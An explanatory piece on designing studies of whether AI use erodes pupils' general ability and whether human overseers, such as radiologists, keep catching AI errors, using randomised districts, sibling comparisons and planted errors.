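To find out whether AI lowers general ability, researchers need groups of people who use different amounts of AI for reasons unrelated to their ability. Li and colleagues did this for a term by using a waiting list. A school system could do it for longer by introducing AI in randomly chosen districts several years before the others.

No district can keep chatbots out of pupils' homes, so introducing AI early in schools would only change how many pupils rely on it. Suppose early introduction raises the share who rely on it heavily from 40% to 70%, and heavy reliance lowers IQ by three points. The district's average would fall by only 0.9 points. Researchers would need about 4,400 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and considerably more if they assigned whole districts rather than individual pupils, because pupils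 in the same district tend to be similar.

Comparing siblings, as Bratsberg and Rogeberg did in Norway, would remove differences between families. But younger siblings also grew up with newer phones and different teaching. Combining the two methods removes any such change that affected all districts equally:

effect of earlier access = (younger − older sibling, early districts) − (younger − older sibling, late districts)

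If younger siblings score 2.0 points below older ones in the early districts and 0.8 points below them in the late districts, the estimated effect is a loss of 1.2 points.

Pupils would take the tests under supervision, without phones or AI. To measure general ability, the tests would need perhaps ten varied parts, including tasks for which people rarely use AI. Some questions, called anchor items, should stay the same every year so that researchers can compare cohorts. Researchers would have to keep these questions secret so that pupils couldn't practise them, and check that the questions measure the same ability in the same way in every cohort (measurement invariance).

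Researchers need to measure effort separately from ability. They could record how quickly pupils answer. Counting skipped questions, as Liu and colleagues did, is less useful because skips also reflect ability. Researchers could also pay a randomly chosen part of each group for correct answers and see whether the gap between the groups closes.

The study should test participants before they start using AI and retest them every year for at least five years. At the end, everyone could practise without AI for several weeks and then take the test again. The table shows how researchers could interpret different results.

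| Result in the early districts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Lower scores that recover when pupils are paid | Less effort |
| Lower scores only on tasks that pupils hand to AI, which recover with practice | Missed practice or a lapsed skill |
| Lower scores only on those tasks, which recover slowly | A skill that pupils never acquired |
| Lower scores on nearly all the tests, despite payment and practice | A fall in general ability |

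### Planting errors to test overseers

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether the overseer catches them. This could show how well today's overseers are doing, which a study of pupils can't. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

A hospital could add old scans, whose diagnoses are already known, to a radiologist's daily work. Some would come with a false all-clear from the AI tool, and others with no AI output. The hospital would have to make sure nobody treated a patient based on a planted scan. It would also have to count false alarms, since a radiologist who flagged every scan would catch every error.

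If radiologists gradually catch fewer errors when using AI but still catch as many without it, they have probably come to trust the tool too much. If they catch fewer both with and without AI, their skill or attention has declined, and testing them after a few days' rest would help show which. If new radiologists do worse without AI than earlier recruits did at the same stage, they may never have learned the skill.

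Testing one person with planted errors would give an imprecise result. If a radiologist catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. To reliably detect a fall from 80% to 75% between two periods, a hospital would need about 1,100 planted errors in each, so it would have to combine results from many people. It would also have to keep the errors equally difficult, even as the AI's real mistakes changed.

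Overseers who know that some errors are planted may watch more carefully than usual, which is good for safety but makes the measured catch rate higher than the rate in ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Overseers might then learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

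### What would count against the worry

The worry about general ability would be much weaker if, after five years or more, pupils in early and late districts still scored nearly the same on varied tests taken without AI and with similar effort. The result would also have to be precise, because in the example above a three-point loss among heavy users lowers a district's average by only 0.9 points. A study that couldn't rule out a difference of that size would leave the question open even if it found no difference.

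The most reassuring result for oversight would be that experienced overseers and new recruits, working without AI, keep catching as many planted errors as their predecessors did. If they also caught at least as many with AI, there would be little reason to think AI assistance was making them worse at the job, even if average IQ fell.
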